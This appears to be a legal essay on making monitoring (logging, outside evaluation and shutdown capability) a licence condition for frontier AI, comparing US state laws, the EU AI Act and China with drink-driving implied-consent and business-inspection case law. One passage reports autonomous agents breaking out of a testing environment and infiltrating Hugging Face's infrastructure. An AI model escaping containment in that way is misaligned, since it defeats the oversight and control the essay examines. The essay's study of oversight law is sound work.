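# Mandatory monitoring as a licence condition for frontier AI

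## Deployment licences and the law on frontier AI in late 2026

A licence is official permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Governments license drivers, pilots, banks and drug makers, and many of these licences impose duties for as long as they last. Truckers, for example, keep electronic logs of their driving hours, and drivers submit to breath tests. Researchers and some legislators have proposed similar terms for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, under which a company could offer such a model to the public only if it accepted monitoring.

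A licence is government permission that a company needs before it starts an activity and that the government can later withdraw. Registration, certification and general legal duties are easily mistaken for licences. Registration requires a company to tell the state who it is and what it does, but not to get approval. Certification confirms that a product or an organisation meets a standard. It often comes from a private body, and a company can often trade without it. A general legal duty applies to everyone in a trade, and a company that breaks it faces a fine or a lawsuit but keeps its right to trade.

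Licences, certificates and registrations overlap in practice. A certificate works as a licence once the law forbids sale without it, and so does a registration that officials can refuse. Whether a statute creates a licence therefore depends less on its label than on whether it is unlawful to run the system without the filing or approval, and then on whether officials can refuse it.

Some requirements a developer meets once, before release, for instance by testing a model for dangerous capabilities and handing over the results. A licence condition is a duty that the holder must keep meeting for the licence to stay valid. Three such conditions are at issue for frontier AI:

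- Logging: the running system produces telemetry, meaning data about its own operation, and the company keeps those records where a regulator can get at them.
- Evaluation access: outside evaluators get the models, staff and records they need to test a developer's safety claims.
- Shutdown capability: the company keeps the technical means to throttle, suspend or stop a deployed system, popularly a kill switch.

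A licence could bind developers, which train frontier models and offer them to others, or agent operators, which run AI agents, often on another company's model. Agents take actions as well as answer questions. The developer can see the traffic that reaches its own servers, while the operator knows which accounts and machines it has given the agent access to. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run a copy, and the developer can no longer log its activity or stop it. A licence that bound only developers would not cover whoever ran that copy.

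### The argument over licensing

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) based their case for licensing on three features of the technology. Dangerous capabilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, and its developer may not notice them. Once the model is in wide use, it is hard to stop people from misusing it. Models also spread quickly through theft or open release, after which the safeguards on the original no longer help. Ordinary enforcement penalises a company after it has broken a rule, which is too late if the harm could be very large, so the government should check first. Regulators of air travel, power generation, drug manufacture and banking already work this way, and the firms they license typically report to them regularly as well as asking permission at the start.

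The same argument supports continuing conditions. Anderljung and colleagues wanted a deployment licence "granted and sustained" on proof that the holder met safety standards, because new information and later enhancements can change what a released model can do. Smith (2024) wrote in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that a licence could therefore require the holder to monitor a deployed model's inputs and outputs for dangerous behaviour. Smith thought many models would probably reveal unknown capabilities or vulnerabilities even after careful testing. If so, a regulator that relied only on pre-release tests would be licensing models it did not yet understand.

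Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. They did not want it for the models of 2023, but AI may have crossed that threshold since. In July 2026, a swarm of autonomous agents broke out of an internal testing environment and infiltrated the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a machine learning platform, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Supporters of tighter rules in New York cite the incident. It is good evidence that developers can lose control of what they build, but weaker evidence for a *deployment* licence, since the agents were still in testing.

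Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated this gap. Companies can use models internally before release, and thieves can steal them then, so they suggested licensing development as a possible complement to licensing deployment. Their closest precedent was the US Federal Select Agent Program, under which people must register, undergo security assessments and submit to inspections just to possess certain dangerous pathogens or toxins. Smith would also license the data centre. Under that plan, Microsoft would hold a licence for the computing cluster, and OpenAI would hold one to train a model there and another to release it.

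Cost is the most obvious objection. Regulation can slow research, including safety research, and a government that moves early may write immature standards into law. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, replied that only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, that they carry them out once or twice a year, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of what development costs. Belfield acknowledged that this reply assumes frontier models will continue to need enormous computing power. It applies better to a pre-release check than to a continuing licence condition, because logging costs grow with use, not with the number of training runs. It also doesn't address the costs to agent operators, some of which will be small firms.

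Critics also worry that licences protect incumbents. A company with a large legal department can handle complicated rules that would drive out a newcomer, and Smith warned that excessive burdens could lock in the dominance of a handful of firms. Anderljung and colleagues conceded the point and proposed subsidies for smaller organisations. Their contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which gives sceptics a reason to question the argument but does not make it wrong. State legislators have mostly responded by exempting companies below a certain revenue from the heavier duties. However, this also exempts a well-funded start-up that has not sold anything yet.

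The objection that regulators lack expertise seems the hardest to answer for monitoring. Smith observed that industry and academia have knowledge of machine learning that the federal government lacks. A regulator without that knowledge can still receive logs and evaluation reports, but it has to take the company's word for what they mean, and Anderljung and colleagues named regulatory capture as the likely result. New York's AI oversight office is a current example. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported on the office's first full-time appointment in September 2026, a little over three months before the law it administers takes effect.

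### American law

In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other US senators introduced a bill that proposed something close to a licence, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). It covered general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and models of that size designed for fields such as biology or cyber operations. Anyone seeking to deploy one would have had to run an evaluation designed by a new office in the Commerce Department and submit the results. The office could then have opened a review of up to 90 days and prohibited deployment if the model posed insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. Knowingly deploying a prohibited model would have carried up to ten years in prison, and other breaches would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

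Strictly, the bill would have given the office a veto rather than a licensing power. The developer had to evaluate the model and notify the office, but did not need approval before release, and the prison term applied only to models that the office had prohibited. The office could prohibit a model only after a review, which began when someone seeking to deploy it gave notice. The bill had no procedure for suspending a model already in use, and it did not require operating logs or a kill switch. It was more careful about expertise, authorising $50 million and requiring the office to employ specialists in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The bill lapsed with that Congress in January 2025. Later bills address particular conditions, with the FRONTIER Act covering outside evaluators and the AI Kill Switch Act covering shutdown.

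Federal policy in 2026 rests on voluntary cooperation. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, but they break no law if they decline. The drafters originally proposed 90 days, according to the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Fenwick also noted that the federal government is a significant customer for many of these companies, so they may feel more pressure to cooperate than the word "voluntary" suggests.

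Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This stops agencies from using section 3 as a source of licensing power but leaves intact any powers they hold under other laws, so it is narrower than the explicit bar Fenwick took it to be. An executive order also cannot prevent Congress from passing a licensing statute. In the same month, Anthropic's models became subject to a licence requirement, a case that belongs with the law on suspension.

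The states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to publish a report when they release a new model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These are general legal duties, and the law does not require developers to apply for permission. A developer that publishes no framework breaks the law and risks a civil penalty, but its model remains lawful to offer.

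Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Because the audit recurs, it is closer to a continuing condition than anything in SB 53. It still appears to be a duty rather than a permission, since a developer that skips the audit breaks the law but does not need the auditor's approval to offer the model.

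Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Much of it follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* found that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. The New York State Senate's bill text defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and, normally every three months, send the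 state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models.

California has no equivalent of New York's section 1428. Under the text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file and payment of its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers matters such as the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and the developer must renew it at least every two years. As with a licence, operating without the filing is unlawful, but the section has no step at which an official approves or refuses the statement. In substance, this is a registration that is compulsory for doing business.

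The penalties fit that reading. After notice and a hearing, the state can charge a developer $1,000 for each day without a filing. A company at the $500 million threshold that stayed unregistered for a year would owe $365,000, or about 0.07% of its revenue, plus its unpaid share of costs. The attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones if a developer fails to transmit a document the Act requires, which arguably includes the disclosure statement. Neither provision lets the state order a model offline. The office may require further information in the statement, so it could perhaps ask a developer to describe its logs or shutdown procedures, but it could not use section 1428 to withhold permission if the answers were poor.

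New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Some legislators want to go further with a bill they call RAISE Act 2.0, introduced at the end of October. It would bring in state-licensed examiners to assess developers' safety practices, but would not require developers to hold a licence. It would also let officials limit the computing power that developers use and allow the attorney general to ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in the state. The bill would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, including start-ups without revenue. Hochul has said that the state could also require a kill switch.

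The federal government threatens all of these state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) named the New York and California statutes as possible prime targets of an earlier Trump order, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The administration has also called for federal law to pre-empt, or displace, state law. The order cannot displace state law by itself; that would take a federal statute, a valid federal regulation or a court judgment.

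### Europe and China

Few governments have stable controls on deployment. The European Union and China are the two large exceptions, and both have enacted rules. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to 31 August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements on an indicator that combined risk mitigation, limits on what systems may do, and control over deployment. Public documents will miss some of what governments do in private.

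The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers frontier models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model falls into this category once its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including through fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

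A provider that fails to notify the Commission infringes the Act and risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission does not approve models before release, and a provider need not wait for an answer. After release, the Commission can evaluate a model itself and call on the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. These powers are similar to the power to suspend a licence, although Europe does not require one.

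The Act does require "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market. In many cases the provider conducts this assessment itself. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

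China comes closest to a true deployment licence. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, a provider whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Although this is called a filing, in practice officials review the submission before a public launch and can delay it. Offering a covered service without the filing is unlawful, and the regulator can order the provider to suspend it. Providers must also cooperate with later inspections and explain their training data and algorithms on request, so the filing in effect carries continuing conditions. The assessment focuses heavily on prohibited content, and the Measures do not cover a model that a company develops and uses without offering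 it to the public in mainland China.

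## Consent given by taking a licence: the drink-driving cases

If a deployment licence required developers to hand over logs and admit outside evaluators, some developer would eventually refuse. The regulator could reply that the company had agreed to such demands by taking the licence. American states have made this argument to drivers since 1953, when New York passed the first implied-consent law. The US Supreme Court has let states penalise, sometimes heavily, drivers who refuse a test, but it has never based a decision on those drivers having actually consented.

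### How an implied-consent law works

States needed these laws because they defined drunkenness by blood alcohol concentration (BAC). Indiana set a legal threshold in 1939 and other states followed, so police needed a way to measure BAC. A breath machine gives a usable reading only if the driver takes a deep breath and blows into it for several seconds. Legislatures secured this cooperation by making it a condition of the privilege of driving, as Justice Alito (2016) described in *Birchfield v. North Dakota*. All 50 states now have such a law.

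The Massachusetts statute that the Supreme Court reviewed in *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979) is a typical example. It treated anyone who drove on a public road as having agreed to a breath test if police arrested them for drunk driving. The officer asked for the test and warned that refusing it meant losing the licence for 90 days. If the driver refused, the officer gave no test and swore a written report, which a witness and the police chief endorsed. The registrar of motor vehicles then had to suspend the licence. After surrendering it, the driver could get an immediate hearing on whether the officer had reasonable grounds and whether the driver had been arrested and had refused the test.

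Under this statute people consented by driving, even if they had never signed anything or held a licence. This consent only let the state penalise drivers who refused to give a sample, and it gave the police no power to take one from them.

### What the Supreme Court has allowed

Donald Montrym refused a breath test after a collision in May 1976, consulted a lawyer, and asked for the test about twenty minutes later, but the police declined. A state court dismissed the drunk-driving charge, but the registrar suspended his licence anyway because the statute required it. Montrym argued that the constitutional guarantee of due process entitled drivers to a hearing before they lost their licences.

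The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It accepted that a driver has a property interest in a licence and that the state cannot make up for weeks of wrongful suspension. But the suspension lasted at most 90 days, the driver could get a hearing at once, and the officer had witnessed the refusal. The majority also thought that a hearing before suspension would encourage drivers to refuse the test and then use the hearing to delay losing their licences. Justice Stewart, dissenting, objected that the trigger was "noncooperation with the police, not drunken driving". He argued that the state was using suspension to make people take tests, so no emergency excused acting on a police officer's word alone.

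In *South Dakota v. Neville* (1983), the police asked Neville three times for a blood sample, and he answered, "I'm too drunk, I won't pass the test." The state had already revoked his licence, so the threat of losing it gave him little reason to agree. But South Dakota also penalised a refusal by letting prosecutors use it as evidence at trial. Neville claimed that this violated the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to compel people to testify against themselves.

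Justice O'Connor, writing for the majority, held that there had been no compulsion. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966) the Court had decided that a state may force a suspect to give blood, because a blood sample is physical evidence and not testimony. If the state could compel the test, it could also let the suspect refuse and penalise the refusal. The right to refuse was "simply a matter of grace" from the legislature. O'Connor also called a one-year loss of the licence "unquestionably legitimate", assuming fair procedures. The Fifth Amendment argument depends on the state's power to demand the test, and later cases narrowed that power under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and usually requires police to get a warrant.

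Missouri police took Tyler McNeely's blood over his objection and without a warrant. The state argued that every drunk-driving arrest is an emergency because alcohol is always leaving the bloodstream. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), the Court rejected that general rule. Officers who can get a warrant without seriously undermining the test must do so, and most states already let them apply by telephone, email or video. Four justices added that states had other tools, including the penalties in implied-consent laws. They treated those laws as an alternative to forced testing rather than as authority for it.

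North Dakota and Minnesota had meanwhile made refusal a crime, and in *Birchfield* the Supreme Court considered when a state could do so. Alito first concluded that police could demand a breath test without a warrant, as part of the search that may accompany a lawful arrest, because the test is barely intrusive, reveals only the alcohol level, and leaves no sample with the police. A blood test pierces the skin and produces a sample that could disclose far more, so it needs a warrant or an emergency. Minnesota could therefore prosecute William Bernard for refusing a breath test, but North Dakota could not prosecute Danny Birchfield for refusing a blood test.

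The states argued in the alternative that Birchfield had consented by driving. Alito replied that "there must be a limit to the consequences" drivers accept by driving, and that a criminal conviction for refusing a blood test exceeded that limit. The opinion expressly cast no doubt on licence suspension or on the use of a refusal as evidence. *Birchfield* therefore distinguishes between civil and criminal penalties only for refusing tests that the police could not otherwise have required. The state may impose both kinds of penalty for refusing a test that the police could require, such as a breath test.

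A third driver, Steve Beylund, agreed to a blood test after an officer wrongly told him that refusing was a crime, and he lost his licence because of the result. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the state court to reconsider whether he had consented voluntarily. North Dakota's highest court upheld the suspension anyway, holding that the rule excluding unlawfully obtained evidence did not apply in an administrative hearing. A regulator that obtained records unlawfully might still be able to use them against a licence holder, at least in North Dakota.

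### Consent that a driver cannot withdraw

In 2019 the Court had a chance to decide whether a statute alone can supply consent. Police in Sheboygan, Wisconsin, arrested Gerald Mitchell, who lost consciousness on the way to hospital. An officer read him the notice offering a chance to refuse, heard no response, and asked the hospital staff to draw blood. Wisconsin law presumes that an unconscious driver has not withdrawn consent, and more than half the states have similar provisions. The state relied on consent and conceded that it had faced no emergency.

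In the Supreme Court's *Mitchell v. Wisconsin*, four justices avoided the consent argument and relied on emergency after all. They reasoned that an unconscious driver needs urgent medical care, which will almost always leave police no time to get a warrant. They also acknowledged that the Court's earlier decisions had not assumed that implied-consent laws "create actual consent to all the searches they authorize". Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, would have held that a statute can never create actual consent, because consent must be voluntary and courts judge voluntariness from all the circumstances. Justice Gorsuch complained that the Court had taken the case to decide the consent question and then resolved it on an entirely different ground (Howe 2019, *Opinion analysis*).

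Several state courts had already decided the question. In *State v. Wulff* (2014), the Idaho Supreme Court held that irrevocable consent does not satisfy the Fourth Amendment, because it prevents courts from asking whether the driver agreed voluntarily. In *Byars v. State* (2014), Nevada's highest court struck down a provision that let officers take blood by force from a driver who objected. The highest criminal court in Texas reached a similar result that year in *State v. Villarreal*. The Kansas Supreme Court went further in *State v. Ryce* (2016) and struck down a law that made it a crime to refuse a test, reasoning that a person who can consent to a search can also withdraw that consent. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, however, had upheld the test of Mitchell's blood.

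These rulings seem right to me as a matter of ordinary language as well as law.

If a driver cannot refuse, the state is imposing a duty, and it would be clearer to call it a duty and defend it as one.

### Britain and Canada

European human rights law comes closer to doing that. In *O'Halloran and Francis v. United Kingdom* (2007), speed cameras had caught two cars speeding, and British police required their registered keepers to say who had been driving. O'Halloran admitted to driving, and a court convicted him based on that admission. Francis refused to answer and was fined. Both argued that the demand violated their right to a fair trial, which includes a right not to incriminate oneself.

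The European Court of Human Rights rejected both claims by fifteen votes to two. It reasoned that people who choose to keep and drive cars accept certain responsibilities under a regulatory regime. It drew on an earlier British judgment in which Lord Bingham explained that this regime exists because cars can cause grave injury, not because driving is a privilege that the state grants. That explanation carries over to AI more easily than the American one, since a company that offers a model is not using a public road. But the Court also stressed that the police had asked for only one fact, the driver's identity, after a suspected offence. It contrasted this with earlier cases in which customs and tax officials had demanded whole classes of documents. A standing demand for all of a developer's logs looks more like the demands in those earlier cases.

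Since December 2018, police in Canada have not needed to suspect that a driver has been drinking before demanding a breath sample, provided they have lawfully stopped the driver and have a screening device with them. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is a crime, with a minimum fine of C$2,000 for a first offence, compared with C$1,000 for a basic first conviction for impaired driving. The duty to give a sample comes from the Criminal Code and doesn't depend on the driver's consent. The power is still narrow, because it requires a lawful stop and the roadside result mainly gives police grounds to demand a more accurate test.

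### Whether harsher penalties reduce refusals

Refusal rates vary enormously between American states. About a quarter of the drivers whom police arrested for drunk driving in 2001 refused a breath test, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, or NHTSA, with rates from 5.3% in California to 84.9% in Rhode Island. Namuswe, Coleman and Berning (2014), in *Breath Test Refusal Rates in the United States*, calculated rates for 34 jurisdictions in 2011 and found an average of 24% and a median of 18%. Some of their figures, as percentages of the tests that police requested, were:

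| State | 2005 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 6 | 4 |
| Nebraska | 6 | 6 |
| Minnesota | 13 | 13 |
| North Dakota | 14 | 21 |
| Louisiana | 39 | 23 |
| Montana | 16 | 46 |
| New Hampshire | 81 | 72 |
| Florida | 40 | 82 |

The data on refusals are poor. Namuswe and colleagues warned that most states do not record every test request, and that many log only the drivers who fail or refuse. Leaving out those who pass makes the refusal rate look higher than it is. Florida's rate doubled in six years, but record-keeping may explain as much of that increase as drivers' behaviour.

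Minnesota offers the best evidence that criminal penalties reduce refusals. Its refusal rate was 24% in 1988, the year before its first criminal refusal law took effect, and about half that in 2011. Alito suggested that the law may partly explain the fall. The national average rose from 19% in 1987 to 24% in 2011, so Minnesota was not following a national trend. But it is only one state, and other things changed there in those 23 years. California had a lower rate than Minnesota without making refusal a separate crime, although its law adds jail time for refusing if a court convicts the driver of drunk driving.

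Whether drivers refuse the test probably depends more on how the penalties for refusing and failing compare than on the severity of either alone. In all five states that NHTSA examined closely, repeat offenders faced lighter consequences for refusing the test than for failing it. In many states repeat offenders also refused more often than first-time offenders, who often did not understand the consequences of either choice. State officials told Namuswe and colleagues that refusal rates would stay high while failing carried heavier penalties, and recommended suspensions for refusal at least as long as those for failure.

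An AI regulator would face the same problem with better-informed opponents. A developer's lawyers would know the exact penalty for refusing and could estimate what was in the logs. The fines in New York's RAISE Act are small compared with the revenue of the large developers it covers. If the logs contained evidence that a model had helped to cause a disaster, the company might well prefer paying the fine to handing them over.

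### Penalties for refusing logs or an evaluation

The drink-driving cases best support suspending a licence when its holder flatly refuses a valid request. *Mackey* relied on the fact that a refusal is easy to verify, and a regulator can verify just as easily that a company sent no logs by the deadline. Disputes over evaluation access will often be less clear. A developer might let evaluators query a model but deny them its weights or internal records, and then insist that it had complied. An official could not settle that by observation, because the answer would depend on what the licence meant by access. Stewart's objection to acting before a hearing is much stronger in such disputes. Taking a widely used model offline would also harm its customers, a kind of harm the Court did not have to weigh when one driver lost a licence for 90 days.

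A regulator could probably also count a refusal as evidence against the company. In *Neville*, the Supreme Court allowed this even in a criminal trial, and it has held since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. But a developer's refusal may prove less than a driver's. A driver has few innocent reasons to refuse a breath test, while a developer may want to protect trade secrets or its customers' conversations. Refusing to release the logs of a single serious incident would be more suspicious than refusing to release everything.

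Criminal penalties are harder to justify. Under *Birchfield*, the state can criminalise a refusal only if the demand was lawful, and a clause declaring that the developer has consented does not make the demand lawful. For business records, the lawfulness of a demand depends largely on the law of administrative searches. Alito noted that a state may make it a crime to obstruct a valid search warrant. A cautious statute would therefore reserve criminal penalties for defying a warrant or court order, and impose civil fines or suspension for refusing a regulator's own request.

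None of these cases would let officials copy a developer's servers over its objection merely because a statute deemed it to have consented. Unlike a driver, a company that negotiates and signs a detailed licence with its lawyers' help has agreed to something specific, so a court might find actual consent. But the company can withdraw that consent, at least for future searches. If it switched off the log feed, the regulator would again have to rely on penalising the refusal.

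### Where the comparison with drivers breaks down

Half of the reasoning in *Birchfield* concerned bodily intrusion, which does not arise with a company, so by that measure even the broadest log request is less intrusive than a blood test. The other half concerned information, and in this respect logs are more like a blood sample than a breath test. A breath test yields a single number, while logs can hold the text of millions of conversations, and a regulator that stores them can search them later for other purposes. A regulator that wanted to stay close to the breath test would ask narrow questions, such as how often a particular safeguard had failed in the past month.

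Much of that information also belongs to other people. A driver who takes a breath test gives up facts about their own body, whereas a developer's logs record what its users typed. Those users never applied for a deployment licence, so it is difficult to say that they agreed to its conditions, even if the company did.

American implied-consent laws also apply only once police have grounds to suspect a particular driver. The nearest equivalent to those grounds for AI would be a serious incident. A licence could let the regulator demand the relevant logs once it received one of the incident reports that California and New York already require. This would tie each demand to a specific suspicion, but it would not help find dangerous behaviour that nobody had noticed.

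The emergency argument is also weaker for logs. Alcohol leaves the bloodstream at a predictable rate and the police cannot stop it, but a developer can keep its logs. If the licence required it to keep them for a fixed period, investigators would usually have time to seek a warrant, as *McNeely* requires of police who can get one in time. An agent that was still doing damage would be a real emergency, but stopping it would then be more urgent than getting its logs.

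Continuous monitoring departs furthest from the drink-driving model. In *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990), the Supreme Court let police stop every driver briefly at a sobriety checkpoint, but officers gave further tests only to drivers who showed signs of intoxication. Even Canada's suspicionless test happens once, at the roadside. An ignition interlock, which makes a driver pass a breath test before the car will start, is closer to continuous monitoring, but legislators mostly reserve it for people with drunk-driving convictions. A licence that required every developer to log its systems continuously would need a justification that did not depend on suspicion. American courts have accepted such a justification for certain businesses, based mainly on how heavily the government has regulated the trade.

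## Inspection and tracking of closely regulated businesses

American inspectors can enter certain businesses, such as gun shops and mines, without a warrant and without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. Courts allow this because the owners chose a trade that the government already regulated closely, and so could expect little privacy in it. If frontier AI were such a trade, a statute could probably let a regulator demand a developer's records on the spot. Otherwise, the developer must get a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before handing them over.

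Businesses have also challenged monitoring on grounds other than the Fourth Amendment. Truckers and charter-boat captains have each defeated a tracking rule because the agency lacked authority for it or had failed to consider something it was required to.

### From liquor dealers to junkyards

An administrative search checks whether a business complies with regulation, whereas an ordinary search looks for evidence of a crime. In *See v. Seattle* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment also covers administrative searches of commercial premises. The Court soon began to make exceptions, which Justice Blackmun combined into a single test in *New York v. Burger* (1987).

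The first exception concerned alcohol. In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), federal agents had forced their way into a caterer's locked liquor storeroom. The Court accepted that Congress could authorise inspections without a warrant in a trade with a long history of supervision. But it ruled against the government because Congress had set a penalty for refusing entry and had not authorised forced entry.

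In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the Court extended the exception to a pawnbroker with a federal licence to sell sporting guns, although federal gun control was much younger than liquor control. The Court reasoned that a dealer who accepts such a licence knows that "his business records, firearms, and ammunition will be subject to effective inspection". This resembles the implied-consent argument about drivers, but the Court treated the licence as a reason the dealer could expect less privacy, and still asked whether the inspection was reasonable.

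Congress had let workplace-safety inspectors enter any business in interstate commerce without a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Court refused to treat the whole American economy as closely regulated and required warrants for these inspections. Inspectors could still get a warrant fairly easily, without alerting the owner, by showing that they had chosen the business under a neutral general plan.

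*Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) concerned stone quarries, which Congress had only recently brought under federal mine inspection. The Court upheld the warrantless inspections because the regulation was pervasive and regular, and it treated how long the industry had been regulated as only one factor. If that factor were decisive, it said, inspectors could never enter a new industry without a warrant, even one as hazardous as nuclear power. As a safeguard, the mining law did not let an inspector who was refused entry force his way in; he had to ask a federal court for an injunction.

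The Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a police inspection of the open lot in Brooklyn where Joseph Burger dismantled cars. In November 1982, five officers asked Burger for the licence and the register of vehicles that New York law required. He had neither, so the officers copied identification numbers from vehicles and parts, checked them against a police computer and found that some of the vehicles and parts were stolen.

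Blackmun first asked whether vehicle dismantling was closely regulated. Dismantlers needed a licence, paid a fee, kept records and faced criminal penalties, and nearly forty other states had similar inspection laws. New York had added its inspection clause only in 1979, but Blackmun described the automobile junkyard as a new branch of the junk trade, which the city had regulated for at least 140 years. Even in a closely regulated industry, an inspection without a warrant then has to meet three conditions:

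1. The government has a substantial interest behind the regulatory scheme.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to further that scheme.
3. The inspection programme is certain and regular enough to substitute for a warrant. It must give owners notice that inspections will come and what they will cover, and it must limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

New York met all three. Thieves stole more than 130,000 cars in the state in 1976, and junkyards were the main market for the parts. Stolen parts passed through a yard quickly, so inspections had to be unannounced. The statute limited inspectors to business hours and to the vehicles and records it covered. The officers could use what they found in a criminal case, because an inspection scheme with a genuine regulatory purpose remains lawful when inspectors discover a crime.

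In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's highest court declined to follow *Burger* when interpreting the state constitution. A New York AI regulator could therefore win under the Fourth Amendment and still lose under the state constitution.

### Hotel registers in Los Angeles

Los Angeles required hotels to record details of their guests, keep the records for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. Refusing was a crime punishable by up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine, and police could arrest the operator on the spot. Motel owners challenged the inspection clause, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them five to four in *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel* (2015).

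Justice Sotomayor's majority opinion rested on the need for precompliance review, which means a business must be able to have a neutral decision-maker review an inspection demand before it can be penalised for refusing. Without that review, the police could search a hotel ten times a day for three months, find nothing, and still arrest the owner for refusing the next search.

Sotomayor did not think this would burden the police much. An officer could issue an administrative subpoena, usually a simple form, without probable cause to think that the hotel had broken a rule. A hotel that suspected harassment could move to quash the subpoena, and an administrative law judge could rule on the motion. If the officer reasonably suspected that the hotel would alter its register, the police could guard the register until the hearing. They could also get a warrant without notifying the hotel. In 2002,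 the Justice Department counted about 335 separate powers that federal agencies held to issue such subpoenas.

The city replied that hotels were closely regulated and so fell outside the usual rule. Sotomayor answered that the Court had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor, guns, mines and junkyards. Unlike those industries, hotels did not inherently pose "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Hotels needed licences, collected taxes and had to change the linen between guests, but many other businesses face similar rules. Citing a brief Google had filed in support of the hotels, Sotomayor said that almost any business would count as closely regulated if general regulation were enough.

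The ordinance would have failed even under the *Burger* test. The city argued that warning hotels would give them time to falsify their registers, but a government could say that about any record-keeping rule. The ordinance also did not limit which hotels the police could search or how often.

Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought it obviously reasonable for police to look through a guest register, especially because traffickers and smugglers use motels. Little wrote in a *SCOTUSblog* analysis, *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, that the decision appeared to restrict the doctrine of closely regulated industries. Lower courts have mostly been less sure. The Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat an industry's danger as one factor in deciding whether it is closely regulated, while the Eighth Circuit seems to require that the industry be dangerous.

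The motel owners in *Patel* never challenged the duty to keep the register, and the Court said that nothing in its opinion called that duty into question. This may be the most useful part of the case for AI, because a state that required developers to keep logs would raise the *Patel* problem only when it asked to see them.

### Electronic logs in trucks

Federal law has limited truck drivers' hours since 1935. For decades drivers recorded their hours on paper, which made the records easy to falsify. In 2010, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration required some carriers to use electronic recorders. According to Overdrive's *Appeals court vacates onboard recorder reg*, the rule applied to all the trucks of any carrier whose rate of hours violations exceeded 10% in a single compliance review.

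The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association and three drivers sued. Judge Wood (2011), in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration*, struck the rule down for the Seventh Circuit because a 1988 law required the agency to ensure that employers did not use such devices to harass drivers, and the agency had not dealt with the issue. The court therefore did not need to decide the drivers' Fourth Amendment argument. For any new rule, the agency would have to explain how harassment differed from legitimate monitoring of productivity, and what would prevent harassment.

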